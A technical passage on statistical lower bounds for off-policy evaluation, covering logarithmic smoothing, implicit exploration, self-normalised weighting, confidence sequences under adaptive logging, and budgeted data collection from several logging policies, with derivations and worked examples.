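Truncation counts every weighted return above the limit as equal to the limit. With a limit of 100, weighted returns of 101 and 300 both count as 100. The bound also includes a range term that grows with the limit. In *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024) study a class of ways to shrink large weights and look for the one that gives the tightest bound.

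They consider one-step decisions, with $n$ independent records from a single behaviour policy. They write outcomes as costs between −1 and 0 and bound the expected cost from above. The formulas here use rewards $r$ between 0 and 1, so the results become lower bounds on the value.

### From moments to a logarithm

Let $w_i$ be the importance weight of record $i$. The class contains every estimator that averages terms $x_i$ with

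$$0\le x_i\le w_i r_i .$$

The user may apply any rule that keeps each weighted reward between zero and its original value, such as truncating it or leaving it unchanged. The mean of the resulting estimator is never above $V$, so a lower bound on that mean is also a lower bound on $V$.

Sakhi and colleagues prove one bound for the whole class. Fix a number $\lambda>0$ before seeing the data and choose how many pairs of moments, $L$, to use. With $\overline{x^k}$ for the average of $x_i^k$ over the records, define

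$$B_L=\overline{x}-\frac{\lambda}{2}\overline{x^2}+\frac{\lambda^2}{3}\overline{x^3}-\dots-\frac{\lambda^{2L-1}}{2L}\overline{x^{2L}}-\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda n}.$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V\ge\frac{e^{\lambda B_L}-1}{\lambda}\ge B_L .$$

The user can compute all of this from the logged data, without knowing the largest possible weight or the true variance. The alternating sum consists of the first terms of the power series for $\log(1+\lambda x)/\lambda$. The proof relies on the fact that stopping after an even number of terms gives a value no larger than the full expression.

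With $L=1$, each record contributes $x-\lambda x^2/2$, which rises until $x=1/\lambda$ and then falls. Increasing a weighted reward beyond $1/\lambda$ would therefore lower the bound, so the best choice is to replace every larger value with $1/\lambda$. Thomas and colleagues use the same truncation, but here it follows from maximising the bound. Sakhi and colleagues note that the common practice of truncating the weight alone before multiplying by the reward is optimal for this bound only if rewards are 0 or 1.

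As $L$ grows without limit, the contribution becomes $\log(1+\lambda x)/\lambda$, which never stops rising. Reducing a weighted reward beforehand can then only lower the bound, so the best choice is $x_i=w_ir_i$. This gives the logarithmic smoothing bound:

$$V\;\ge\;\frac1\lambda\left[\exp\!\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log(1+\lambda w_ir_i)-\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right)-1\right].$$

The power series converges only when $\lambda x$ is at most 1, so Sakhi and colleagues prove this version separately, for every $\lambda>0$.

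With $\lambda=0.07$, a weighted reward of 8 contributes 5.8 to the second-moment bound and 6.4 to the logarithmic one. A weighted return of 316, the largest in the mountain-car data, would contribute 7 after truncation but 45 with the logarithm. Although the logarithm has no upper limit, the variance of the smoothed average is at most $1/(\lambda n)$. A larger $\lambda$ reduces the variance but increases the downward bias.

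### How tight the bound was in tests

Like Huh and Seo, Sakhi and colleagues converted classification data sets into contextual bandits. They used 11 data sets, including kropt, which has 18 labels. In the kropt test, choosing the correct label gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and choosing any other label gave the same reward with probability 0.2. The behaviour policy favoured wrong labels for some classes, while the evaluation policy almost always chose the correct one, so its value was about 0.80. The table shows how far each bound fell below the true value, as a share of that value.

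| Bound | 256 records | 2,048 records | 16,384 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised | 1.000 | 0.649 | 0.257 |
| Empirical Bernstein with truncated weights | 0.917 | 0.441 | 0.138 |
| Implicit exploration | 0.373 | 0.171 | 0.041 |
| Second-moment bound ($L=1$) | 0.364 | 0.197 | 0.049 |
| Logarithmic smoothing | 0.362 | 0.159 | 0.035 |

With 256 records, the empirical Bernstein bound was about 0.07 and the logarithmic bound about 0.51. Most of this improvement does not depend on the logarithm, since implicit exploration and the second-moment bound come close to the logarithmic bound. Logarithmic smoothing gave the tightest bounds overall across about 500 combinations of data sets, noise levels and policies.

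All these results come from one-step problems with a single behaviour policy. Sakhi and colleagues expect the method to perform poorly when there are extremely many actions, as importance weighting generally does. They leave sequences of decisions to future work.

### A derivation for several policies

The bound extends to several behaviour policies. The short derivation below adapts the proof and is not from the paper.

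Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be independent, non-negative terms with means $m_1,\dots,m_n$, and let the average of these means be $V$. Fix $\lambda>0$ in advance.

1. Because the terms are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\prod_i(1+\lambda X_i)\Big]=\prod_i(1+\lambda m_i).$$

2. The geometric mean of positive numbers is at most their arithmetic mean. The arithmetic mean of the factors $1+\lambda m_i$ is $1+\lambda V$, so

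$$\prod_i(1+\lambda m_i)\le(1+\lambda V)^n .$$

3. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its mean with probability at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, therefore,

$$\prod_i(1+\lambda X_i)\le\frac{(1+\lambda V)^n}{\delta}.$$

4. Take logarithms, divide by $n$ and solve for $V$:

$$V\;\ge\;\frac1\lambda\left[\exp\!\left(\frac1n\sum_i\log(1+\lambda X_i)-\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right)-1\right].$$

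The inequalities still hold when incomplete coverage lowers the average of the means below $V$. With own-policy weighting and full coverage, every $m_i$ equals $V$, so the second step does not loosen the bound. Mixture weighting needs that step because its terms have different means in different batches. The bound holds for mixture weighting as long as all records share one $\lambda$ and the batches have the proportions that define the mixture.

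In the running example with mixture weighting, a successful A is worth 0.4, a successful B 1.6, and a failure 0. Suppose $\lambda=0.12$ and the log's frequencies match their expected values. Successful A's make up 20% of the records and contribute $\log1.048\approx0.047$ each, and successful B's make up 35% and contribute $\log1.192\approx0.176$ each. The average over all records is 0.0708, and subtracting $\ln(20)/1000\approx0.0030$ leaves 0.0679. The bound is then $(e^{0.0679}-1)/0.12\approx0.585$. For own-policy weighting, $\lambda=0.07$ works well.

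| 95% lower bound | Own-policy weighting | Mixture weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.414 | 0.578 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.445 | 0.564 |
| Logarithmic smoothing | 0.538 | 0.585 |

The gain is large for own-policy weighting, where the bound is loose mainly because of a few weights of 8, but it is not large enough to reach the threshold of 0.55. The gain is smaller for mixture weighting, which has already removed those weights. Using the normal approximation, the operator would approve this safe policy in about 97% of logs, compared with 93% using Hoeffding's inequality.

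### Choosing lambda

For small $\lambda$, the bound is approximately

$$\bar X-\frac{\lambda S^2}{2}-\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda n},$$

where $S^2$ is the variance of the pooled terms. The best choice is about $\lambda=\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/(nS^2)}$, for which the bound is close to $\bar X-\sqrt{2S^2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$. This resembles the empirical Bernstein bound without its range term.

The operator has to choose $\lambda$ without looking at the records, but can guess $S^2$. If the operator assumes that both actions succeed 55% of the time, which would put the policy at the threshold, the known mixture weights imply a variance of about 0.45 and $\lambda\approx0.116$, and the bound is still 0.585. A poor choice of $\lambda$ can lower the bound by more than the method raises it. Sakhi and colleagues used $\lambda=1/\sqrt n$ in their evaluation tests, which is 0.032 for 1,000 records and would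 give only 0.536 here. The operator can also try ten values on the same records with $\delta/10$ for each, which would give about 0.567 if one of the ten is close to the best. Setting aside part of the log to choose $\lambda$ is also valid, as it is for truncation limits.

Own-policy weighting allows a separate $\lambda_k$ for each policy, because each record's mean is at most $V$. The same argument then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

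$$\sum_i\log(1+\lambda_{k(i)}V)\;\ge\;\sum_i\log(1+\lambda_{k(i)}X_i)-\ln(1/\delta),$$

where $k(i)$ is the policy that produced record $i$. The lower bound is the smallest $V$ that satisfies this inequality. In the running example, 0.02 for policy 1 and 0.25 for policy 2 raise the bound from 0.538 to 0.587. Policy 2's records alone would give 0.586, so policy 1's batch adds almost nothing.

Own-policy weighting does slightly better than mixture weighting here, although its estimate has higher variance even with the best batch weights. This is because the second step of the derivation treats the difference between the batch means, 0.256 and 1.024, as if it were noise, which lowers the mixture bound by about 0.008.

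### Whole trajectories and negative terms

The derivation also works when each term is the weighted return of a whole trajectory. In the twenty-step version of the running example, the mean squared mixture weight was about 15. With 1,000 trajectories and $\lambda=0.02$, the bound would be at most about 0.30 below the value if the log's averages matched their expectations. The divergence-based bound of Papini and colleagues subtracts 0.37. Their bound is also valid only when computed with the true mean squared weight or an upper limit on it. Here that number is used only to choose $\lambda$, so a wrong guess makes the bound looser but still valid.

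Sakhi and colleagues leave the doubly robust form to future work because its contributions can be negative. But the product argument can handle some negative terms, because it only requires that $1+\lambda X_i$ is never negative. This holds if no contribution can be less than $-a$ and $\lambda$ is below $1/a$. The policies must also have full coverage, because missing records can make the estimate too high when contributions can be negative.

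With mixture weights and perfect predictions from separate data, the contributions in the running example are at least −0.48, so $\lambda$ can be anything up to about 2. Setting $\lambda=0.14$ gives a bound of 0.597, compared with 0.58 from both Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein bound for the same contributions. With long trajectories, however, a contribution could be as low as minus a billion. Then $\lambda$ would have to be below one billionth, and the term $\ln(1/\delta)/(\lambda n)$ would be so large that the bound would be useless.

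### Implicit exploration

Instead of changing the weighted reward, a user can increase the denominator of the weight. Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023), in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*, do this with the implicit exploration estimator, which comes from research on online learning:

$$\hat V_\gamma=\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\pi_e(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i)+\gamma}\,r_i,\qquad \gamma>0 .$$

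No weight can exceed $1/\gamma$, however rarely the behaviour policy took the action. For a fixed policy and a fixed $\gamma$, with rewards between 0 and 1,

$$V\ge\hat V_\gamma-\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\gamma n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. This bound needs only the log and the probabilities of the recorded actions.

The estimate can also be too low, and here the guarantee takes a different form. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the shortfall $V-\hat V_\gamma$ is at most

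$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\gamma n}+2\gamma C_\gamma,\qquad C_\gamma=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_a\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)+\gamma}\,q(s,a)\Big],$$

where $q$ is the true expected reward. Since $q$ is unknown, the user cannot compute exactly how much the method may lose. This does not affect the validity of the lower bound. Gabbianelli and colleagues stress this difference between the two directions. Non-negative weighted rewards can produce an estimate that is far too high but rarely one that is far too low, so an inequality that treats both errors alike is needlessly cautious.

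The proof shows how implicit exploration relates to the logarithm. Because $\pi_e r$ is at most 1,

$$\frac{\pi_e r}{\pi_b+\gamma}\;\le\;\frac{\pi_e r}{\pi_b+\gamma\pi_e r}\;\le\;\frac{\log(1+2\gamma wr)}{2\gamma}.$$

The last expression is the logarithmic contribution with $\lambda=2\gamma$, so logarithmic smoothing with this $\lambda$ always gives a bound at least as high as implicit exploration does, as Sakhi and colleagues prove. The difference is largest when there are few records, when rewards are well below 1, or when the evaluation policy spreads its probability over many actions.

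Gabbianelli and colleagues say their results extend easily to a different behaviour policy for each record. The same inequalities also justify mixture weighting, which uses the average policy $\pi_{\text{avg}}$ in place of $\pi_b$. In the running example, the best values of $\gamma$ give bounds of 0.507 with own-policy weighting and 0.555 with mixture weighting, each about 0.03 lower than the corresponding bound from logarithmic smoothing.

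Applying the same formula to whole trajectories would be valid but almost useless. The probability of a long action sequence is tiny under any policy that randomises, so $\gamma$ dominates the denominator. In the twenty-step example, a sequence of 16 B's and four A's has probability 0.000045 under the evaluation policy, so with $\gamma=0.037$ it could contribute at most 0.0012, whatever its importance weight. Logarithmic smoothing avoids this problem because it acts on the ratio of the probabilities.

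### Exponential smoothing

Exponential smoothing raises the behaviour policy's probability to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat V_\alpha=\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\pi_e(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i)^\alpha}\,r_i .$$

With $\alpha=1$ this is the ordinary weighted average. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the denominator larger, especially for rare actions. In the running example with $\alpha=0.9$, policy 1's weight for B falls from 8 to 6.4, while its weight for A hardly changes.

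As Sakhi and colleagues describe it, the original bound for this estimator serves mainly for training policies. It can be computed from the log, but only if the user can look up the behaviour policy's probability for every action in each recorded situation. The bound also has to hold for many policies at once, which costs something even when there is only one to judge. One of its terms is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}},$$

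which is about 0.063 for 1,000 records and $\delta=0.05$. In the running example, logarithmic smoothing with mixture weights subtracts only 0.055 in total.

A user can instead apply the moment bound of Sakhi and colleagues, because exponential smoothing never raises a non-negative weighted reward. By the derivation above, the logarithmic version also holds for data from several policies, whether the denominator uses the probabilities of the policy that logged each action or those of the average policy. But the logarithmic bound is highest when the weighted rewards are unchanged, so exponentially smoothing them first would only lower it.

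### Dividing by the sum of the weights

The estimator that divides by the sum of the weights, which the bootstrap bounds only approximately, is called self-normalised:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_iW_iR_i}{\sum_iW_i}.$$

It always lies between the smallest and largest observed rewards, so even an enormous weight cannot push it above 1. Because its bias can be upward, a valid lower bound has to correct for it. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, prove such a bound. For any $x\ge2$, with probability at least $1-2e^{-x}$,

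$$V\ge B\,\max\{0,\hat V_{\text{SN}}-\varepsilon\}-\sqrt{\frac{x}{2n}},$$

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{2(Q+U)\Big(x+\tfrac12\ln\big(1+\tfrac QU\big)\Big)}.$$

Here $Q$ measures how much influence single records have on the estimate. Let $Z$ be the sum of the weights. For each record $k$, draw a new action from the behaviour policy in the same situation, which gives a new weight $W_k'$ and a new sum $Z^{(k)}$. Then

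$$Q=\sum_k\mathbb E\left[\left(\frac{W_k}{Z}+\frac{W_k'}{Z^{(k)}}\right)^{2}\,\middle|\,W_1,\dots,W_k,\;s_1,\dots,s_n\right],$$

and $U$ is the mean of $Q$ given only the recorded situations. The factor $B$ corrects the bias:

$$B=\min\left\{1,\;\left(\mathbb E\left[\frac{n}{\min_k(Z-W_k)}\,\middle|\,s_1,\dots,s_n\right]\right)^{-1}\right\}.$$

It is close to 1 when the two policies are similar and falls as they become less alike. The last term of the bound, $\sqrt{x/(2n)}$, accounts for the fact that the recorded situations are only a sample.

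All these quantities depend on the situations and the action probabilities but not on the unknown reward distribution. The user can therefore estimate them by simulation, repeatedly drawing new actions from the behaviour policy in the recorded situations. The user has to be able to query the behaviour policy for every action, and the confidence level has to allow for simulation error.

The theorem assumes that the records are independent and come from one behaviour policy, and that in every situation exactly one action earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. The reward assumption suits classification, where one label is correct, but not the running example, where both actions sometimes succeed in the same situation.

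The bound is also loose when the evaluation and behaviour policies differ little. If they are identical, every weight is 1 and $Q=U=4/n$. With 1,000 records and $\delta=0.05$, $\varepsilon$ is then 0.25 and the last term is 0.04, while Hoeffding's inequality would subtract only 0.04 in total. Kuzborskij and colleagues report that their bound was tighter than the main alternatives on synthetic and real data. Sakhi and colleagues used the same experimental design but found the bound looser than the empirical Bernstein bound with truncated weights, as in the kropt table. The empirical Bernstein bound depends heavily on its truncation limit, which might explain the disagreement.

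With several behaviour policies, the simulation could draw each action from the policy that produced the record. Own-policy weighting would keep the right mean reward in every recorded situation, so the theorem could plausibly be extended to it, but this would need its own proof. Extending the theorem to mixture weighting is harder because the weighted terms have the right mean only when averaged over the batches, while this bound holds the recorded situations fixed, and these differ from batch to batch.

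*Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (Spear, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) combines the limited range of self-normalised estimates with the linearity of the ordinary weighted average. Its estimator did better than self-normalisation in experiments, particularly when the assumed behaviour policy was wrong. The theoretical result is only that the estimate approaches the true value as the data grow, which gives no bound for a fixed number of records.

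## What changes when the policies were deployed one after another?

The bounds so far assume that the records are independent and that the behaviour policies were chosen without looking at the log. Most operators instead run policy 1 for a while, study its results, and then pick or train policy 2. This practice, called adaptive logging, makes later records depend on earlier ones, because the earlier rewards helped decide which policy produced the later records. Users or conditions may also change between the oldest records and the newest, which is called drift. The dependence has a clean mathematical solution, but there is none for drift.

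### Why dependence matters for the weights

Let $X_i$ be the own-policy weighted return of record $i$, and suppose the operator chose the policy $\pi_i$ after seeing the first $i-1$ records. Given those records, $\pi_i$ is a fixed policy, so the earlier proof applies to it unchanged:

$$\mathbb E[X_i\mid\text{records }1,\dots,i-1]=V(\pi_e).$$

If coverage is incomplete and returns are non-negative, the left side is at most $V(\pi_e)$. Own-policy weighting therefore stays unbiased however the operator picks the next policy, as long as the environment doesn't change.

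Mixture weighting loses this property because its denominator includes policies that the operator chose after the record was made. Take the running example with only two records. The operator runs policy 1 once, runs it again if the action succeeded, and otherwise switches to policy 2. Own-policy weighting gives 0.64 on average, the true value. The mixture estimate averages

$$\tfrac12\,(0.64+0.43\times0.64)+\tfrac12\,(0.57\times1.024)\approx0.75 .$$

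Mixture weighting normally offsets policy 2's high average of 1.024 by giving policy 1's successes small weights. That never happens here, because policy 2 enters the mixture only when policy 1's record was a failure, which counts as 0 whatever its weight. When policy 1 succeeds, it is the only policy in the log, so a successful B keeps its weight of 8.

The bias shrinks with larger batches. If the operator runs policy 1 for 500 records and switches policies for the next 500 when policy 1's success rate falls below 0.43, the estimate is too high by only about 0.004. But the proofs for mixture weighting no longer apply. Fixing the batch sizes in advance does not restore them if the operator trained policy 2 on policy 1's rewards, because the weights of policy 1's records then still depend on those rewards.

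Random assignment avoids the problem. Suppose the system tosses a fair coin for each user to choose between policies 1 and 2. Given the past, each action then has probability 0.5, so 0.4 and 1.6 are the correct own-policy weights for the combined system. An operator who runs policies side by side can use the average of their action probabilities within each period, even if the policies or the assignment probabilities change between periods.

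### A bound that holds at every moment

The product argument behind logarithmic smoothing needed independence only to multiply means. With adaptive logging, the user can multiply them one record at a time. Fix $\lambda>0$ and let

$$M_n=\prod_{i=1}^n\frac{1+\lambda X_i}{1+\lambda V},\qquad M_0=1 .$$

Given the past, each new factor has a mean of at most 1, so the expected next value of $M_n$ is never above its current value. A process with this property is a supermartingale. Ville's inequality limits how high a non-negative supermartingale can ever climb:

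$$\Pr\big(M_n\ge1/\delta\ \text{for some }n\big)\le\delta .$$

Stopping $M_n$ the first time it reaches $1/\delta$ cannot raise its mean above 1, because the stopping rule uses only the past. By Markov's inequality, the process therefore reaches $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$.

Taking logarithms and solving for $V$ gives the same logarithmic smoothing bound as for independent records. It also covers behaviour policies chosen from earlier results. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it holds for all $n$ at once, so the operator can stop at any time.

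How operators decide when to stop matters because they usually collect more data when a result is inconclusive. With normally distributed estimates and two equally spaced checks, at least one ordinary 95% lower bound lies above the true value about 8% of the time. This probability approaches 100% as the number of checks grows without limit.

In the running example, own-policy weighting with $\lambda=0.07$ gave a bound of 0.538 after 1,000 records, just below the threshold of 0.55. The operator can continue logging, and if the proportions stay the same and the frequencies match their expected values, the bound reaches 0.55 after about 1,360 records. The operator can deploy at that point with the error rate still at most 5%.

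With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.07, however, the bound approaches 0.583 rather than 0.64 as data accumulate. To close the gap, $\lambda$ has to fall over time. The proof still holds with a different $\lambda_i for each record, provided the user chooses each one before seeing that record. The user can therefore use the rewards from one batch to choose $\lambda$ for the next. The bound is then the smallest $V$ that satisfies the inequality, as with separate values of $\lambda$ for each policy.

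### Confidence sequences as bets

A sequence of bounds that are all valid together with probability at least $1-\delta$ is called a confidence sequence. Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, construct one by imagining a sceptic who bets against the claim that the policy's value is $v$. The sceptic starts with a wealth of 1, and each record multiplies it by

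$$1+\lambda_1(w-1)+\lambda_2(wr-v).$$

The sceptic sets the stakes $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ using only earlier records and keeps them small enough that the wealth can't become negative. If $v$ is the true value, both $w-1$ and $wr-v$ average zero, so the sceptic can't expect to gain, and by Ville's inequality the wealth ever reaches $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. The confidence sequence consists of every $v$ for which the wealth has not yet reached $1/\delta$, so poor bets widen the bounds but don't invalidate them.

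Logarithmic smoothing is the special case $\lambda_1=0$ and $\lambda_2=\lambda/(1+\lambda v)$, where the factor above becomes $(1+\lambda wr)/(1+\lambda v)$, as in $M_n$. The additional bet on $w-1$ uses the fact that weights average 1, much as a control variate does.

Karampatziakis and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated sequences of 100,000 records, with weights as large as 100. The error rate of the version that bet on both rewards and $w-1$ approached the permitted 5% from below, while the version that bet only on rewards was more conservative than necessary. Their main algorithm processed 500,000 records in 32 seconds, whereas two versions with more exact bets took about 3 hours and 4.5 hours. The main algorithm requires a known upper limit on the weights, but the simpler version without the bet on $w-1$ does not.

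One proposed use of such a sequence is gated deployment. The current policy keeps running while the system computes bounds on the candidate's advantage over it, and the candidate takes over once the lower bound rises above zero. Each record contributes $wr-r$, since the current policy's own rewards estimate its value directly. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the candidate was better by about 0.17. At 99% confidence, the lower bound rose above zero after 657 records on average, while an A/B test needed 440, half of them from the candidate. The off-policy method took longer, but no user receives the candidate's decisions until it has passed. If the candidate had been worse, the A/B test would have exposed 220 users to it.

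The method assumes independent records from one fixed behaviour policy. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extends it to policies that can change after every record, based on all the data so far. For non-negative weighted rewards, the bound stays the same. It needs no limit on the largest weight, which helps when nobody knows in advance how extreme a learning algorithm's probabilities will become.

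They illustrate this with a treatment that most patients receive with probability 1/5, but a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. Nearly all weights for the treatment are 5, although one could be 1,000. A bound based on the range would have to allow for 1,000 throughout. Their bounds instead adapt to the variance in the data, using stakes of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\hat\sigma^2_{t-1}\,t\,\ln(1+t)}}$$

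at record $t$, up to a cap, where $\hat\sigma^2_{t-1}$ is the variance estimated from earlier records.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues also cap the reward predictions to avoid the huge negative contributions that made doubly robust bounds useless for extreme weights. They replace each prediction $g(s,a)$ with $\min\{g(s,a),\,k/w(s,a)\}$, so that no contribution can fall below $-k$. The estimate remains unbiased because the capped value is just another prediction. In the running example, with perfect predictions, a failed B from policy 1 contributed −4.96. With $k=1$, the prediction for B drops from 0.7 to 0.125, and the contribution becomes −0.82. In their simulations with easily predicted rewards, a larger $k$ made the bounds tighter in long logs but looser in short ones.

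Their theorems exclude algorithms that pick one action deterministically given the past, including the popular upper-confidence-bound algorithms, which always choose the action with the highest optimistic estimate. Logs from these algorithms do not cover an evaluation policy that randomises. For non-negative rewards, the supermartingale argument still gives a valid but loose lower bound. In the running example, the weighted rewards would average 0.56 rather than 0.64 if the logs contained only action B. Thompson sampling, which picks actions at random according to how likely each is to be the best, provides coverage, but the operator must be able to compute its action probabilities.

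### Logarithmic smoothing over repeated deployments

Confidence sequences judge one policy that the operator fixed in advance. In repeated deployment, the next candidate usually comes from training on the whole log. Haddouche and Sakhi (2026), in *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing*, prove a bound that holds for all candidates in a class and after every deployment. Batch $j$ contains $m$ records from policy $\pi_j$, which the learner chose using all earlier batches. Written for rewards between 0 and 1, their estimator after $N$ records is

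$$\hat V_{\text{LS}}(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_j\sum_{i\in\text{batch }j}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\lambda}\log\!\Big(1+\frac{\lambda r_i}{\pi_j(a_i\mid s_i)}\Big).$$

They describe each candidate as a random choice among deterministic rules, with a distribution $Q$ that says how likely each rule is. The user fixes a reference distribution $P$ before seeing any data. Then, for a fixed $\lambda$ and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

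$$V(\pi_Q)\ge\hat V_{\text{LS}}(\pi_Q)-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda N}$$

for every $Q$ and after every batch. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$ measures how far the candidate has moved from the reference, so a candidate that fits the log closely has to pay for that freedom.

The proof starts with the supermartingale for a single deterministic rule and averages it over $P$. The average is also a supermartingale, so Ville's inequality applies to it. A standard inequality then extends the result from $P$ to any other $Q$, which adds the divergence term and loosens the bound.

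For a single policy chosen in advance, $Q=P$ and the divergence is zero, but the bound is still looser than before because the candidate's probability is now outside the logarithm. In the running example with $\lambda=0.07$, the bound is 0.508 instead of 0.538, so the earlier formula is better when there is only one candidate.

Haddouche and Sakhi also bound the difference between a candidate's value and the average value of the policies deployed so far, with each policy weighted by its number of records. Their bound again uses the terms $wr-r$, as in gated deployment. The variance of these terms can go to zero as the deployed policies approach the best one, which speeds up learning. But the past average may be the wrong standard for a safety constraint. In the running example, replacing policy 2 with the evaluation policy would lower the value from 0.67 to 0.64, although 0.64 is above the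 past average of 0.55.

The experiments convert classification data sets into contextual bandits and start from a policy that guesses uniformly. The total number of records is fixed, and only the number of deployments varies. The table gives the final policy's value, which can be at most 0.80.

| Deployments | Digits, basic | Digits, adjusted | 100 object classes, basic | 100 object classes, adjusted |
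|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.674 | 0.678 | 0.197 | 0.207 |
| 5 | 0.758 | 0.766 | 0.344 | 0.380 |
| 10 | 0.782 | 0.791 | 0.406 | 0.455 |
| 100 | 0.781 | 0.789 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

"Adjusted" is the algorithm based on differences. Redeployment helps most when there are 100 actions, because uniform guessing rarely tries the right one, while an improved policy tries it more often and collects more useful records. Both algorithms outperformed an earlier sequential method that learns only from the latest batch, although that method came close to the basic algorithm on the 100 object classes. These results are evidence that the bound is a good training objective, but they don't measure how close it comes to the true value or how often it fails.

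### Approximate bounds from adaptive data

The t-test requires the average to be approximately normal, and adaptive logging can prevent this even in large samples. Suppose a learning algorithm sees a few early failures of action B and almost stops using it. Any later records of B then have very large weights. In another run, B succeeds early, so the algorithm keeps using it and all weights stay moderate. The variance of the estimate depends on early luck, so the estimates across runs follow a mixture of narrow and wide distributions.

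*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2021) restores approximate normality by multiplying each record's term by a factor that shrinks when the term's expected variance is high. The user has to know this factor before the action is drawn; otherwise the terms would no longer have the correct mean. In the running example, weighted rewards have standard deviations of about 2.0 under policy 1 and 0.5 under policy 2, so a record from policy 2 would count about four times as much. Zhan and colleagues (2021) extend the approach to contextual bandits, where the factor can also depend on the situation. These intervals become accurate only as the sample grows.

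Mixture weighting can also be approximately valid if the proportions of the policies converge. Biswas and Zhu (2026), in *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers*, prove this for the doubly robust form. They start with an estimator that uses the limiting proportions in its denominator. Its terms have the right mean given the past, up to errors that average zero, so a central limit theorem for dependent data applies. They then show that replacing the limiting proportions with the actual ones changes the estimate by much less than its standard error, and they assume that the fitted reward model has a similarly small effect. The resulting variance equals the minimum that Kallus and colleagues derived for fixed batch sizes.

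The result requires the proportions to converge to a fixed mix. That condition fails if an operator uses policy 1's first results to decide whether to keep or replace it permanently, because the final mix then depends on chance, however much data follow. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of behaviour policies in which only the number of records from each varies, so it does not cover a series of newly trained policies. In both cases, own-policy weighting with a confidence sequence is the better choice for a safety test, despite its higher variance.

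### Which policy to sample next

Biswas and Zhu need converging proportions because they study an operator who can buy more records from existing policies, each at a known price. The policies themselves can't be changed, and the goal is to evaluate one or more new policies as precisely as possible within a budget. With $N_k$ records from policy $k$ and $n$ in total, they measure the remaining uncertainty about one evaluation policy by

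$$G(N)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}[v(s)]}{n+1}+\mathbb E_s\sum_a\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s)^2\,\sigma_r^2(s,a)}{1+\sum_kN_k\pi_k(a\mid s)} .$$

$G$ is the minimum variance of the doubly robust estimator, with ones added so that it is finite before any data arrive. The algorithm collects the next record from the policy within the budget that reduces $G$ most per unit of cost.

In the running example with 500 records from each policy, the next record from policy 2 reduces $G$ about 5.5 times as much as one from policy 1, because the evaluation policy mostly takes B. The operator should collect the next record from policy 2 unless it costs more than 5.5 times as much. If records from both policies cost the same, the ideal log contains about 14% policy 1 and 86% policy 2, which lowers the variance from $0.29/n$ to $0.22/n$. This is slightly below the $0.23/n$ from running the evaluation policy itself and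 averaging its rewards.

The operator doesn't know the reward variances, so the algorithm estimates them from the records collected so far and updates the estimates regularly. With several evaluation policies, it aims to reduce the largest of their variances, using a smooth approximation to the maximum. If the mixture gives too little probability to an action that some evaluation policy needs, the algorithm collects data from the policy with the fewest records. Otherwise, a poor early estimate could keep the algorithm from collecting the data that would correct it.

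The simulations used five behaviour policies and four evaluation policies. At the largest budget, the worst error among the four evaluation policies was within about 2% of the error from a plan based on the true reward variances, and 42% to 51% lower than when buying only the cheapest records. Repeatedly solving for the best overall plan was about as accurate but took roughly nine times as long. These plans were also based on spending the full budget, so their early purchases were less useful if collection ended early. In 500 repetitions of two of the simulated problems, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 94.4% to 96.6% of the time.

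A further test used data on 2,139 patients from ACTG 175, a randomised trial that compared four treatments in adults with HIV. The reward was the change in the number of CD4 immune cells after about 20 weeks. To know the true policy values, Biswas and Zhu simulated rewards from a regression fitted to the trial, and invented the behaviour policies and prices. The best plan took about 81% of the records from the cheapest policy, 16% from another and 3% from a third. With a budget of 12,000, the algorithm's worst error was 0.0188, compared with 0.0186 for a plan based on the true reward variances and 0.0212 when buying only the cheapest records. The test shows that the method works with realistic patient characteristics, but it doesn't show how the method would perform with real outcomes.

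### When conditions change between deployments

Dependence between records doesn't change what is being estimated, since every record still tells us about the same $V(\pi_e)$. With drift, the evaluation policy has a different value in each period, and the operator wants to know its value in the next period.

Suppose a system assigns each of 1,000 users a month to policy 1 or policy 2 with equal probability. Action A's success rate stays at 40%, but action B's falls over time, perhaps because users get tired of B.

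| Month | Success rate of B | Value of the evaluation policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 5 (after deployment) | 0.4 | 0.40 |

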